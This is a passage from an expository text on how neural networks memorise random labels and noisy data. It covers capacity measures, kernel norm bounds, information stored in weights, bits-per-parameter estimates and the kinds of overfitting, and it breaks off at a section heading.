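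Despite the slow start, fitting entirely random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. Zhang and colleagues also tested intermediate noise levels on CIFAR-10. They gave each label a probability p of being replaced with a random class, and raised p from 0 to 1 in steps. The networks fitted every label at every noise level. Training time and test error rose steadily with p, and test error reached 90% when all labels were random. It stayed below 90% at intermediate levels, so the networks had learned the pattern in the remaining correct labels even though they also fitted the random ones.

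When only some labels are random, neural networks learn the pattern in the data before they fit the random labels. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained networks on sets with 20% to 80% random labels. Accuracy on held-out images peaked while training accuracy was still low, then declined as the networks fit the random labels.

### Weight decay, dropout and augmentation

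Practitioners use several standard methods, collectively called regularisation, to reduce overfitting. Weight decay penalises large weights. Dropout randomly switches off some units at each training step. Data augmentation alters the training images slightly, for example by cropping, flipping or rotating them, so that the network rarely receives the same image twice.

With true labels, these regularisation methods improve test accuracy, but the networks do well without them. On ImageNet, test accuracy was 59.80% without regularisation, 72.95% with augmentation alone and 77.84% with all three methods. For the small Inception network on CIFAR-10, cropping and weight decay together raised test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%.

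Regularisation mostly failed to stop networks from memorising random labels. With the default weight decay, the small Inception network and the larger perceptron still reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the smaller perceptron reached 99.21%, but AlexNet failed to converge. Inception reached 99.93% with random cropping and 99.28% with flips and rotations, although it needed more epochs and a change to one training setting. On ImageNet, training accuracy on random labels was 87.81% with weight decay and 91.18% with both weight decay and dropout, compared with 95.20% with neither.

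Arpit and colleagues reached a different conclusion by varying the strength of each method instead of using the default. At each setting, they compared how well a network fitted random CIFAR-10 labels with how accurately a network trained on true labels classified held-out images. Dropout worked best, and at suitable strengths it greatly reduced the fit to random labels while barely reducing accuracy on held-out images. Adding adversarial training, in which the network also trains on images altered to mislead it, strengthened the effect. The two sets of results are compatible, since a method that fails at its default strength may work at a higher one. Arpit and colleagues describe the methods as slowing memorisation, so some of their networks might have fitted more of the random labels with longer training.

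### How fitting noise differs from learning a pattern

Networks that can memorise random labels might also memorise true ones. Arpit and colleagues looked for differences between training on random labels and training on true ones, mainly using perceptrons on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They compared real data with two noisy versions, one with random labels on real images and the other with random pixels in place of the images.

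If a network stored its examples one by one, no example should be easier to learn than another. Arpit and colleagues trained a perceptron for one epoch from 100 random starts and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With random pixels, the counts varied about as much as they would if every example had the same chance of being classified correctly. The results for real images with random labels fell in between, which suggests that the network used some patterns shared between images even though the labels were unrelated to the images.

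Another experiment measured how strongly each training example influenced the loss later in training. In a small network trained on 1,000 digits, only some of the real examples had a large influence, whereas almost all of the noise examples did. Arpit and colleagues also searched for small changes to held-out CIFAR-10 images that would make the network classify them differently, altering no pixel value by more than 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 255. They found such changes for many more images when the network had trained on noise. A network that fits noise thus divides the space of images into smaller and more irregular regions.

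These results show that networks behave differently on real data than on noise, but do not rule out memorisation of real data. Becker and colleagues detected such memorisation in a network trained on true ImageNet labels.

### What early layers learn from random labels

A network trained on random labels can still learn statistical properties of the images themselves. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) prove that, under certain assumptions, this training gives the filters in the first layer the same principal components as the image patches they are applied to. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours is a list of 27 numbers, and so is a filter applied to it. The principal components of the patches are the uncorrelated directions in which they vary, ordered by how much they vary. For example, overall brightness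 varies a great deal because neighbouring pixels tend to be light or dark together.

The proof uses symmetry, assuming that the inputs follow a normal distribution centred on zero and that the initial filters are equally likely to point in any direction. Reversing the sign of every input's and every initial filter's coordinate along one principal component v₁ gives inputs and filters that are exactly as probable as the originals. Inputs enter the first layer only through inner products ⟨w, x⟩ with a filter w, and these do not change. Training therefore goes through the same steps and ends with the reflected filters, so a trained filter and its reflection are equally probable. For any other principal component v₂, the product ⟨w, v₁⟩⟨w, v₂⟩ changes sign under the reflection, so its average must be zero. The trained filters' coordinates along v₁ and v₂ are therefore uncorrelated, as the inputs'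 are. The proof requires labels that are independent of the inputs, because a real label such as "cat" may not fit the reflected input.

Maennel and colleagues also found close alignment on CIFAR-10, although photographs do not follow a normal distribution. The alignment occurred with true labels too, probably because a patch of a few pixels contains almost no information about the class. The proof does not determine how much the filters vary along each component. In the experiments, the filters' variation along a component first rose with the data's variation along it and then fell. Maennel and colleagues could not fully explain this pattern.

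### When random labels speed up later training

Features that fit the images can be useful for another task. Maennel and colleagues trained VGG16, a convolutional network, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, and then on 25,000 other images. The network fitted the second set faster than a network starting from scratch, whether the new labels were true or random. Training also makes the weights larger, which can speed up later learning by itself, but the network was still faster after they scaled the weights back to their original size before the second stage. However, its final test accuracy on true labels was lower than without the first stage.

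To test whether alignment was responsible, they replaced the trained filters of a small network with new ones drawn at random with the same variances and correlations. The new filters gave almost the same speed-up. They then constructed filters for three successive layers directly from the statistics of the images, without any training on random labels. After 100 updates on true labels, this network reached 40% test accuracy, compared with 31% for one with ordinary random initialisation. After 1,000 updates, the accuracies were 56% and 53%.

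With a different scale of initial weights and a different number of random classes, the first stage slowed down the second. Maennel and colleagues traced this to the later layers. The units in these networks output zero whenever their total input is negative, and a unit that outputs zero for every image no longer learns. When the labels changed, many units in the later layers began to output zero at once, some permanently. Widening one layer from 64 to 1,024 units reduced the slowdown, because enough active units remained. Becker and colleagues' results also suggest that the later layers are where details of individual images matter. In their network, an added layer could predict almost none of the random labels from the output of the first block, but many of them from that of later blocks.

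Yu and Guth (2026), in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, measured the speed-up more precisely, using a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. After about five epochs of warm-up, each further epoch of training on one set of random labels saved about one epoch on another set. This was roughly true even when the two sets shared no images. For a while, each epoch of training on random pixels saved more than one epoch. Alignment with photographs can't explain this, because independent random pixels vary equally in every direction.

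The benefit does not require memorisation either. Yu and Guth generated new random-pixel images for every epoch, so no image was repeated and the network's accuracy stayed at chance, yet it still fitted the later task faster. By contrast, drawing new random labels for the same photographs after every epoch made later training slower than training from scratch. Yu and Guth suggest that this is because a new label for an old image contradicts the earlier label, a conflict that does not arise when the images are new.

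Yu and Guth also looked for the part of the network responsible for the benefit. The weights of the last layer had grown about 24-fold, and scaling them back removed their contribution. The convolutional layers had grown by only 14%, and after training on random labels their contribution remained when they were rescaled. Keeping only the variances and correlations of these weights preserved part of that contribution, so the explanation by Maennel and colleagues is correct but incomplete. All these measurements come from one architecture.

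A network trained on one set of random labels after another can lose its ability to fit new ones. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, trained a four-layer perceptron on MNIST in this way. At first it fitted each set completely, but after 50 sets its training accuracy had fallen to chance. Blending each set of labels gradually into the next prevented most of the decline. A larger convolutional network with weight decay kept nearly perfect training accuracy on CIFAR-10 even when the labels changed abruptly.

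### Is a memorising network a lookup table?

Attri and Guth tested whether neural networks are like lookup tables, which store each answer separately and are identical when built from the same data. They trained 20 convolutional networks from different starting weights on each of three versions of CIFAR-10: the original images and labels, the original images with one fixed set of random labels, and random pixels in place of the images.

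The 20 networks in each group eventually agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On unseen images, those trained on true labels still largely agreed, but those trained on random labels disagreed more and more as their confidence rose. Their answers for an unseen image were spread evenly over the ten classes across different starting weights. The networks disagreed about as much as if each had picked a class at random when the images were random pixels. Disagreement was somewhat lower for random labels on photographs, so these networks may still have a little in common.

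Gu and Tresp had reported a similar contrast in 2019, using four networks of three architectures. They generated images that one network assigned strongly to a given class, then fed them to the other three. Networks trained on true labels gave nearly the same outputs, while networks trained on random labels gave very different ones.

A network could act as a kind of lookup table for unseen images by giving each one the label of the most similar training image. If all 20 networks did this with the same measure of similarity, their predictions on unseen images would match. Their predictions differ, so they don't all follow the same such rule, although each network could still have its own measure of similarity.

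The time needed for memorisation is a more direct test of separate storage. If a network stored each label independently, it would need to see an image equally often whether the training set contained 3,000 images or 50,000. Attri and Guth trained networks on five sets of 3,125 to 50,000 images and recorded t₉₅(n), the number of epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy on n images. Each epoch presents every image once, so this is also the number of presentations per image. It fell as the set grew, and the results followed the formula

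t₉₅(n) = a + b/n

With a fixed batch size, a was 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels. b was nearly the same in all three cases, between 72,000 and 78,000. For random labels, the formula gives about 59 presentations per image with 3,125 images and about 36 with 50,000.

Multiplying the formula by n gives the total number of presentations, an + b. For random labels, this is about 35 presentations per image plus a fixed number of roughly 75,000, or 700 updates at the batch size used. A larger set spreads the fixed number over more images. The images may therefore share an initial phase of training, after which each additional image needs about the same number of presentations. That would be closer to a lookup table than the falling number of presentations first suggests, except that the network has to build the table before it can fill it. The shared phase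 is unlikely to be the full explanation, because 75,000 presentations are only one and a half epochs on the full training set, whereas in Yu and Guth's somewhat different network the savings continued to grow with each epoch of earlier training.

The formula is based on a single run for each set size and condition, and Attri and Guth offer it only as a compact description of their measurements. It also depends on the training method. When they raised the batch size and learning rate in proportion to the size of the set, networks trained on random labels still needed fewer presentations in larger sets. With random pixels, the benefit disappeared in the larger sets, and networks trained on 12,500 images or more did not memorise them all within 100 epochs.

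Arpit and colleagues had found the opposite trend. Their perceptrons on MNIST needed more epochs to fit a larger set completely, especially when it contained random-pixel images. Limited capacity might explain the difference. Attri and Guth found that a network must be about 1.3 times as wide to memorise twice as many random labels, so a network close to its limit may slow down as it has to fit more examples with the same weights. The two studies with opposite trends also differ in architecture and data, and neither varied these factors in a way that would show which of them explains the difference.

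Nobody yet knows why training on one arbitrary label helps with another. Shared features of photographs cannot fully explain this, because the effect also appears with random pixels. Attri and Guth propose measuring whether the weight updates for different examples tend to point in similar directions, but they have not done this experiment. If the updates do align, an update for one image would also reduce the loss on others.

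## What grows inside a model as it fits noise

Training a network on random labels does not raise the Rademacher complexity of its hypothesis class, because the formula for R̂(H) contains the inputs and the random signs but not the training labels. If a network can fit random labels, its class has a complexity near 1 even when the network is trained on true labels.

The labels affect which function training selects. In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) distinguish the capacity of a whole class from the complexity of one function in it. They measure each function's complexity, for example by the size of its weights, and consider the subclass of functions that are no more complex. True labels may need only a small subclass, which gives a good bound, while random labels need a much larger one. Fitting random labels therefore raises the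 complexity of the chosen solution, or of the smallest subclass that contains it. A bound based on the architecture alone is the same for true and random labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists margins, norms and compression among the other factors that an informative bound must take into account.

### The smallest norm that fits the labels

For kernel methods, the size of the solution has an exact formula. These methods use linear functions h(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ of the features φ(x), and the question is how short w can be if h(xᵢ) has to equal yᵢ for every training example. Any w is the sum of a combination of the training feature vectors and a remainder perpendicular to all of them. The remainder has no effect on the training outputs and only adds length, so the shortest solution has the form w = Σ αᵢφ(xᵢ). Its outputs on the training inputs are Kα, where K is the kernel matrix.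 Setting Kα = y gives α = K⁻¹y, provided K has an inverse, and the squared norm is

‖w‖² = αᵀKα = yᵀK⁻¹y

If the labels are independent random signs, only the diagonal entries contribute on average, as in the norm-ball bound, so the average squared norm is tr K⁻¹.

Take two photographs whose feature vectors have length 1 and similarity 0.8. The inverse of K has 2.78 on the diagonal and −2.22 off it, so

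yᵀK⁻¹y = 5.56 − 4.44·y₁y₂

To fit the two labels, the weight vector needs a squared length of at least 1.11 if they are equal and 10 if they are opposite. The average of these minimums over independent random signs is 5.56, and it would be lower if the two labels tended to agree. Opposite labels require a longer weight vector because the feature vectors are only 0.63 apart, while the output has to change by 2 between them. The length must therefore be at least 2/0.63 = 3.16, which gives a squared length of 10.

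For more than two inputs, the eigenvectors of K take over the role of "equal" and "opposite". An eigenvector is a pattern of values over the training set that K only multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue. If v₁, …, vₙ are the eigenvectors, each of length 1, and λ₁, …, λₙ their eigenvalues, then

yᵀK⁻¹y = Σ (vᵢᵀy)² / λᵢ

In the example, the pattern of equal values has eigenvalue 1.8 and the pattern of opposite values has eigenvalue 0.2. Labels are easy to fit if they mostly follow patterns with large eigenvalues, which give similar inputs similar values. Independent random labels are spread evenly across all patterns on average, including those with small eigenvalues, which are harder to fit.

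### From the norm to a bound

The complexity of a norm ball of radius B is at most B·√(tr K)/n. If the feature vectors have length 1, the smallest ball containing the shortest solution therefore has a complexity of at most √(yᵀK⁻¹y / n). If a fixed weight vector of length 10 produced the labels, the shortest solution has length at most 10 for any number of examples, so for n = 10,000 the complexity is at most 0.1. If the labels are random signs, the squared length of the shortest solution averages at least n, because the eigenvalues of K average 1 and their reciprocals therefore average at least 1. For n = 10,000, a squared length of n gives a radius of 100 and an upper bound of 1 on the complexity.

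This argument has a gap, because the generalisation bound applies to a class chosen before seeing the sample, whereas the radius √(yᵀK⁻¹y) depends on the training labels. The usual solution is to fix a sequence of nested balls in advance, with radii 1, 2, 3 and so on, and apply the bound to all of them at once. If the bound for radius j fails with probability at most δ/(j(j+1)), the failure probabilities sum to at most δ, so all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. After training, one can therefore use the bound for the smallest ball that contains the solution.

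This loosens the bound only slightly. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the confidence term rises from 0.041 for a single class to 0.061 for the ball of radius 10 and 0.076 for radius 100. Rounding the radius up to a whole number adds at most 0.01 to the complexity. Together, the balls still contain functions that fit any labels, but each function now has its own guarantee, which depends on its norm.

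### The same quantity in a wide network

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proves a counterpart for a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. Gradient descent trains only these first-layer weights, starting from small random values, to minimise the squared difference between the network's outputs and the labels.

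In a very wide network, no single unit has to change much. Almost every unit therefore stays active on the same inputs as at the start, and the output is nearly a linear function of the weights. This makes the network behave like a kernel method. For inputs of length 1 with similarity s, the entry of its kernel matrix is s multiplied by the probability that a random unit is active on both inputs:

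Kᵢⱼ = s · (π − arccos s) / 2π

The two photographs with similarity 0.8 now cost 2.4 with equal labels and 11.0 with opposite ones.

Arora and colleagues show that gradient descent travels a distance of about √(yᵀK⁻¹y) from the initial weights. After k steps of size η, the difference between the labels y and the outputs is (I − ηK)ᵏy, where I is the identity matrix. Each step moves the weights by η times this difference, multiplied by a matrix Z that contains the features. The steps form a geometric series that sums to ZK⁻¹y. Since ZᵀZ is approximately K, the squared length of this sum is about yᵀK⁻¹y. Gradient descent thus arrives at the solution closest to its random starting point.

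The diagonal entries of this K are ½, so a ball of radius B around the starting point has a complexity of about B/√(2n). Using nested balls as above, Arora and colleagues obtain

test error ≤ √( 2yᵀK⁻¹y / n ) + a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√n

The main term of the bound does not depend on the number of hidden units. If the labels are a linear function of the inputs with a coefficient vector of length 1, √(yᵀK⁻¹y) is provably at most 3, so the main term is at most about 0.042 for n = 10,000. For random signs, the average of yᵀK⁻¹y is at least 2n, and a value of 2n makes the main term 2. Any valid bound must be at least 0.5 in this case, since no learner can average a lower error on new random labels.

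The same eigenvalues explain why random labels take longer to fit. Each step multiplies the part of the difference along eigenvector i by 1 − ηλᵢ. With the first kernel matrix for the two photographs and η = 0.5, each step leaves 10% of the difference when the labels are equal, so it falls to 1% in two steps. When the labels are opposite, each step leaves 90%, and reaching 1% takes 44 steps.

To compare true and random labels, Arora and colleagues used 10,000 training images from two classes of MNIST and the same number from two classes of CIFAR. The true labels lay mostly along eigenvectors of K with large eigenvalues, while random labels were spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors. Training was slower on the random labels, and extremely slow on labels that followed the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. As the share of random labels increased, √(2yᵀK⁻¹y/n) closely tracked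 the rising test error.

Part of that rise in test error was unavoidable because the experiment randomised the same share of the test labels, so the results are weaker evidence about error on clean labels. The network was also far narrower than the theory requires. It had 10,000 hidden units, but the theorem on training speed needs a width that grows at least as fast as n⁷, which is 10²⁸ for 10,000 images.

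### Distance from the starting weights

Deeper networks have no such formula, but we can still measure how far their weights move. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, did this for networks with four hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The distance between the initial and final weights grew with the share of random labels, and the increase was larger for larger training sets. With clean labels, the distance typically grew with the sample size n at a rate between n^0.25 and n^0.4, so ten times as much data made it 1.8 to 2.5 times as long. In the kernel calculation, the norm needed to fit random labels grows at least as fast as √n, or 3.2 times for ten times the data.

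Random initial weights have a large norm that grows with the width of the network, so the weights are far from zero before training begins. Their distance from the initial weights after training mostly stayed constant or fell as Nagarajan and Kolter widened their networks, though it rose slightly in some very wide ones. They suggest that this distance might explain why test error does not get worse with width, and they prove a complexity bound that does not depend on width for networks with linear units. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) still lists as open the question of whether such a bound holds for ordinary, non-linear networks.

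### Why norms need margins

Comparing the norms of two trained classifiers can be misleading. In a ReLU network without biases, dividing all the weights by 10 makes the norm ten times smaller without changing any predicted class. Under cross-entropy loss, a network that already classifies every training example correctly can still lower the loss by making its outputs larger, so the norm keeps growing for as long as training continues. Neyshabur and colleagues point out that the final norm then mostly reflects when training stopped.

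Neyshabur and colleagues therefore divide the norm by the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Scaling up the outputs increases both the norm and the margin. The kernel calculation needed no such correction because it fixed every output at +1 or −1. For a whole training set, they use the margin that 5% of the examples fall below, since the smallest margin may depend on a single unusual image.

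With this correction, Neyshabur and colleagues compared VGG networks trained to zero error on subsets of CIFAR-10 with true or random labels. They used four measures: the product of the layers' Euclidean norms, the product of their spectral norms, and two "path norms", which add up the products of weights along every path from input to output. (The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.) All four were higher for random labels, and the difference widened as the training set grew. They had expected this, because each additional random label needs new capacity, whereas an additional true label may already fit the pattern the network has learned.

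Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, tracked such measures while training an AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and random labels, without regularisation. The product of the spectral norms, which limits how fast the output can change with the input, closely followed the generalisation gap, while the Euclidean norm of the weights did not. The product kept growing after the gap levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed this growth.

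The distribution of margins over the training images looked similar for true and random labels, so the network fitted both with about the same confidence. Bartlett and colleagues then divided the margins by the network's spectral complexity, which is the product of the layers' spectral norms times a factor that depends on the size of each layer's weights relative to its spectral norm. The normalised margins were clearly smaller for random labels, because fitting them required a function that changes much faster between images.

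A network can have a small normalised margin without having fitted noise. By this measure, CIFAR-100 with its true labels looked about as difficult as CIFAR-10 with random labels, even though CIFAR-100 contains a pattern to learn. Bartlett and colleagues consider this consistent with the high test error on CIFAR-100. The measure may therefore reflect how difficult a task is in general, with random labels as the extreme case.

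*De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds* (2020) reports experiments in which the norm of the weights, the loss at a fixed margin and a measure of the loss's curvature also increased with the share of random labels, in networks of different depths and widths. These increases don't establish whether any of the quantities is small enough to give a useful bound for a large network.

### The bits that the weights must hold

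The norm depends on which labels the coin flips produce. In the two-photograph example, it is nine times as large for "cat, dog" as for "cat, cat". The information in the labels depends only on how they were generated, so it is the same for both outcomes. A fair coin flip carries one bit, so n independent binary labels generated this way carry n bits. If a model can return all n labels when given the inputs, its weights must contain those bits, because the inputs carry no information about the labels.

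Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, define the amount of label noise stored in the weights as the mutual information I(w; y | x). This is how much knowing the weights w reduces uncertainty about the labels y once the inputs x are known. If photographs completely determine their labels, there is no uncertainty to reduce, so the quantity is zero even for a network that has learned to tell cats from dogs.

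Cross-entropy rewards storing this information. Harutyunyan and colleagues use a formula by Achille and Soatto that splits the expected training loss, summed over the examples, into three parts:

loss = H(y | x) − I(w; y | x) + mismatch

Here H(y | x) is the entropy of the labels given the inputs, which measures the noise in the labels. The mismatch between the predicted and true label probabilities is never negative, so the loss can fall below H(y | x) only if the weights store some of the noise.

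A model that fits only part of the noise needs fewer bits. For fair coin flips and an expected training error r, the result of Harutyunyan and colleagues becomes

I(w; y | x) / n ≥ 1 − H(r), where H(r) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r)

A model with no training errors needs one bit per label. The minimum falls to 0.53 bits at 10% errors, 0.19 at 25%, and less than 0.01 at 45%. The first few percentage points of improvement over guessing therefore require very little information, and the last ones require much more.

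This inequality also links the bits to Rademacher complexity. If a class can label the sample in N different ways, log₂ N bits are enough to specify the chosen labelling, so the weights cannot hold more than log₂ N bits about the labels. For random signs, the average lowest error is r = (1 − R̂(H))/2, and 1 − H(r) is at least R̂(H)²/(2 ln 2). Together, these give R̂(H) ≤ √(2 ln N / n), the bound from Massart's lemma. A class therefore has low complexity on a sample if log₂ N is much smaller than n, the number of bits needed to describe the random labels.

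With more than two classes, each label carries more information. Harutyunyan and colleagues consider MNIST with 80% of the labels changed to a random wrong digit. An algorithm that stores no label noise gets at least 80% of this training set wrong on average. If it stores one bit of noise per example, the minimum falls to 40.5%, and a perfect fit takes about 3.3 bits per example. They trained a network with four hidden layers on such data. With dropout or weight decay, its training accuracy soon rose above 20%, which means it had begun to store the noise. When they instead updated the classifier with gradients that a second network predicted without access to the labels, training accuracy stayed at 20%.

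The information that the weights contain about the whole training set also gives an upper bound on the generalisation gap. Harutyunyan and colleagues cite Xu and Raginsky's result that, for the zero-one loss, the expected gap is at most √(I/(2n)), where I is this information in nats and n is the number of training examples. Fitting n binary labels chosen by coin flips requires I to be at least n ln 2, so the bound is at least 0.59 for every n, compared with a true gap of 0.5. More data does not tighten the bound, because the amount of stored noise grows in proportion to the sample size.

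Measuring the information in a trained network is difficult because mutual information describes a distribution of possible labels and weights, whereas a trained network has one fixed set of each. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) calls defining the information in weights an open challenge. One alternative is to measure the length of the shortest description of the weights that one can find. Other researchers have observed this length grow during training on noisy labels. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) instead compares a network's internal features with those of a network with random weights. Its results suggest that features learned from random labels differ from random features because they encode the labels.

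### How many bits a parameter can store

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured storage by training language models on random strings. A language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the preceding ones. Each string had 64 tokens drawn independently from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a model gives a string probability p, the string can be encoded in −log₂ p bits. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so any saving below 704 bits must come from information stored in the weights about that particular string.

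They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture, ranging from about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, for a million steps each. The models memorised small sets completely. With larger sets, the total amount stored stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The largest model in their table, with 6.9 million parameters, stored 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 complete strings or 25 of the 704 bits in each of a million strings.

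Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision did not serve as storage. These values are lower bounds on what the architecture could store, since gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026) later applied the method to LoRA adapters in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* These adapters are small sets of additional weights trained on top of a frozen model. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on random labels instead of random strings.

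| Study | Data | Trained weights | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | Whole model, 16-bit | 3.51 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | Whole model, 32-bit | 3.83 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random strings | Whole model, 2.2 million parameters | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random strings | LoRA adapters on the same model | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | Whole model, two layers | 0.785 |

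Tan and colleagues found that measured capacity varies with the length of training and with which parameters are trained. When they trained the whole model, it was 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000. Three adapters of almost the same size stored between 2.03 and 3.06 bits per parameter, depending on which layers they modified. An adapter on a frozen network with random weights stored 0.71 bits per parameter, because the network's output layer could not give any token a probability above about 2%. Adding a single trainable number to scale the outputs raised the capacity to 3.23 bits per parameter.

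The number of bits a model stores per parameter also depends on how often it sees each fact in training. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites measurements of about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Song and Ye's lower figure comes from a different task, models and training procedure, so it doesn't necessarily mean that labels are harder to store than strings.

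The networks that fitted random labels on CIFAR-10 would have had more than enough capacity to store them, even at 0.785 bits per parameter. Random labels from ten classes carry 3.32 bits each, or about 166,000 bits for 50,000 images. The smallest of Zhang and colleagues' networks had 1.2 million weights, so it had to store only 0.14 bits in each. The comparison is rough because the capacity estimates come from transformers and these networks were image classifiers.

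The share of the capacity that the labels fill also affects training time. Song and Ye divided the number of bits in the labels by the estimated capacity of the model and called the result f. For f between 0.02 and 0.51, the number of epochs needed to fit 99% of the random labels was approximately

12 · exp(11.1 f)

This gives about 37 epochs if the labels fill a tenth of the capacity, and about 3,100 if they fill half. A larger training set fills more of the same network's capacity, so the formula predicts more epochs. This fits the idea that limited capacity slowed Arpit and colleagues' networks on larger sets, although the value of f for those networks is unknown.

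## How memorised label noise affects error on new data

If every label is random, no method can beat chance on new data, so memorising the labels doesn't increase the error. Memorising can increase it when only some labels are wrong. For example, random flips might change a share p of the labels in a large set of cat and dog photographs. A model that interpolates fits the wrong labels along with the right ones, and how much the flips increase its error on new photographs depends on the method.

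### The nearest-neighbour case

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new photograph the label of the most similar training photograph. Each training photograph is its own nearest neighbour, so the training error is zero as long as no photograph occurs twice with conflicting labels. Suppose that p = 0.2, that a photograph always determines the species, and that the sample is so large that the nearest neighbour almost always shows the same species. The neighbour's label is then wrong one time in five, so the error on clean test labels is about 20%.

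If random flips also change a fifth of the test labels, the classifier makes an error when exactly one of the two labels, the neighbour's or the test photograph's, is wrong:

0.2 · 0.8 + 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.32

A perfect classifier has an error of 0% on clean test labels and 20% on noisy ones. Memorising the flipped training labels adds 20 percentage points of error on clean test labels but only 12 on noisy ones, because a wrong memorised label sometimes matches a wrong test label. More data does not reduce this increase, because the nearest neighbour becomes more similar but its label is still wrong one time in five.

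Taking a majority vote among several neighbours reduces the error. With five neighbours, the prediction is wrong only if at least three of them have wrong labels, which happens 5.8% of the time. With eleven neighbours, the error falls to 1.2%. But a voting classifier no longer interpolates, since the neighbours of a mislabelled training photograph usually outvote its own label.

### Three kinds of overfitting

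Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by their expected test error as the number of training examples n goes to infinity. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest that any predictor could achieve, catastrophic if it approaches that of random guessing (1 − 1/K for K equally common classes), and tempered if it approaches a value in between. For regression, where the loss is the squared difference from the true value, overfitting is catastrophic if the error grows without limit.

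The table shows the errors for two balanced classes with 20% of the labels flipped.

| Method or kind of overfitting | Error on clean labels | Error on noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0% | 20% |
| Five neighbours voting (tempered) | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| One nearest neighbour (tempered) | 20% | 32% |
| Catastrophic | 50% | 50% |

Fitting noisy data in one dimension gives an example of each kind of overfitting. A polynomial that passes through all n noisy points swings more widely between them as n grows, so its overfitting is catastrophic. Joining neighbouring points with straight lines gives tempered overfitting, because each wrong value distorts the fit only as far as the next point on either side. For overfitting to be benign, the function must return to the true value almost immediately on either side of a noisy point. One method that does this averages all the training values, with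 weights that go to infinity as the distance to a training point goes to zero. The resulting curve has a narrow spike at each noisy point and is close to the truth elsewhere.

### What decides the kind in kernel regression

For kernel regression, the kind of overfitting depends on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … decline. These are the counterparts of the kernel matrix's eigenvalues for the whole input distribution, and each belongs to a pattern of values over the inputs. Mallinar and colleagues start from an existing formula for the test error. Regression recovers a fraction Lᵢ of pattern i, where

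Lᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ)

and the number κ is such that the fractions add up to n. As n grows, the error from the true function disappears, and the error on noisy test values approaches the noise variance σ² multiplied by

n / (n − Σ Lᵢ²)

If the eigenvalues fall very steeply, regression recovers the first n patterns almost completely and the rest hardly at all. The squares of the recovered fractions then add up to nearly n, and the factor becomes enormous. If the fractions have the same total but are spread over 2n patterns, at one half each, the factor is 2. With 100n patterns and fractions of 0.01, it is 1.01, so noise does little harm when the fit spreads it over many patterns.

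Mallinar and colleagues find that if the eigenvalues λᵢ decline as a power law, i^(−a) with a > 1, the factor tends to exactly a, so overfitting is tempered. The Laplace kernel, which falls exponentially with distance, has a = 1 + 1/d for inputs in d dimensions, as does the kernel of a very wide ReLU network. In ten dimensions, the error of both kernels therefore settles 10% above the noise variance. The eigenvalues of the Gaussian kernel decline faster than any power law, which makes its overfitting catastrophic. Benign overfitting requires an extremely slow decline, and Mallinar and colleagues knew of no standard kernel whose eigenvalues decline that slowly in a fixed number of dimensions.

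A fixed ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, makes the fit benign with any of these kernels, but the function no longer passes through the training values. The formula relies on an approximation from statistical physics that treats the patterns as structureless random variables. In simulations, the three kinds of fit appeared where the formula predicts.

### Measurements on trained networks

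Mallinar and colleagues trained a wide residual network, a type of deep convolutional network, to distinguish animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, using different shares of flipped training labels. When the network fit every training label, test error rose with the share of flipped labels. At each noise level, it settled above zero as the training set grew. Across several classification tasks, a share p of flipped labels tended to produce an error of about p on clean test data, as with the nearest neighbour classifier. A three-layer perceptron could not learn even to label every input 1 when a small share of its training labels were wrong.

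When training was stopped at the best moment, networks classifying photographs of the house-number digits 0 and 1 came close to zero test error even with many flipped labels, while networks trained to interpolation did not. In a regression task, training and test error fell together until the test error was nearly optimal. Once the training error dropped below the noise variance, which is possible only by fitting noise, the test error rose. Arpit and colleagues had observed the same early peak in accuracy.

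The definitions concern infinitely large samples, but these datasets were moderately sized. The measurements therefore do not rule out a slow decline in error on far larger sets.

### Why small and typical networks are tempered

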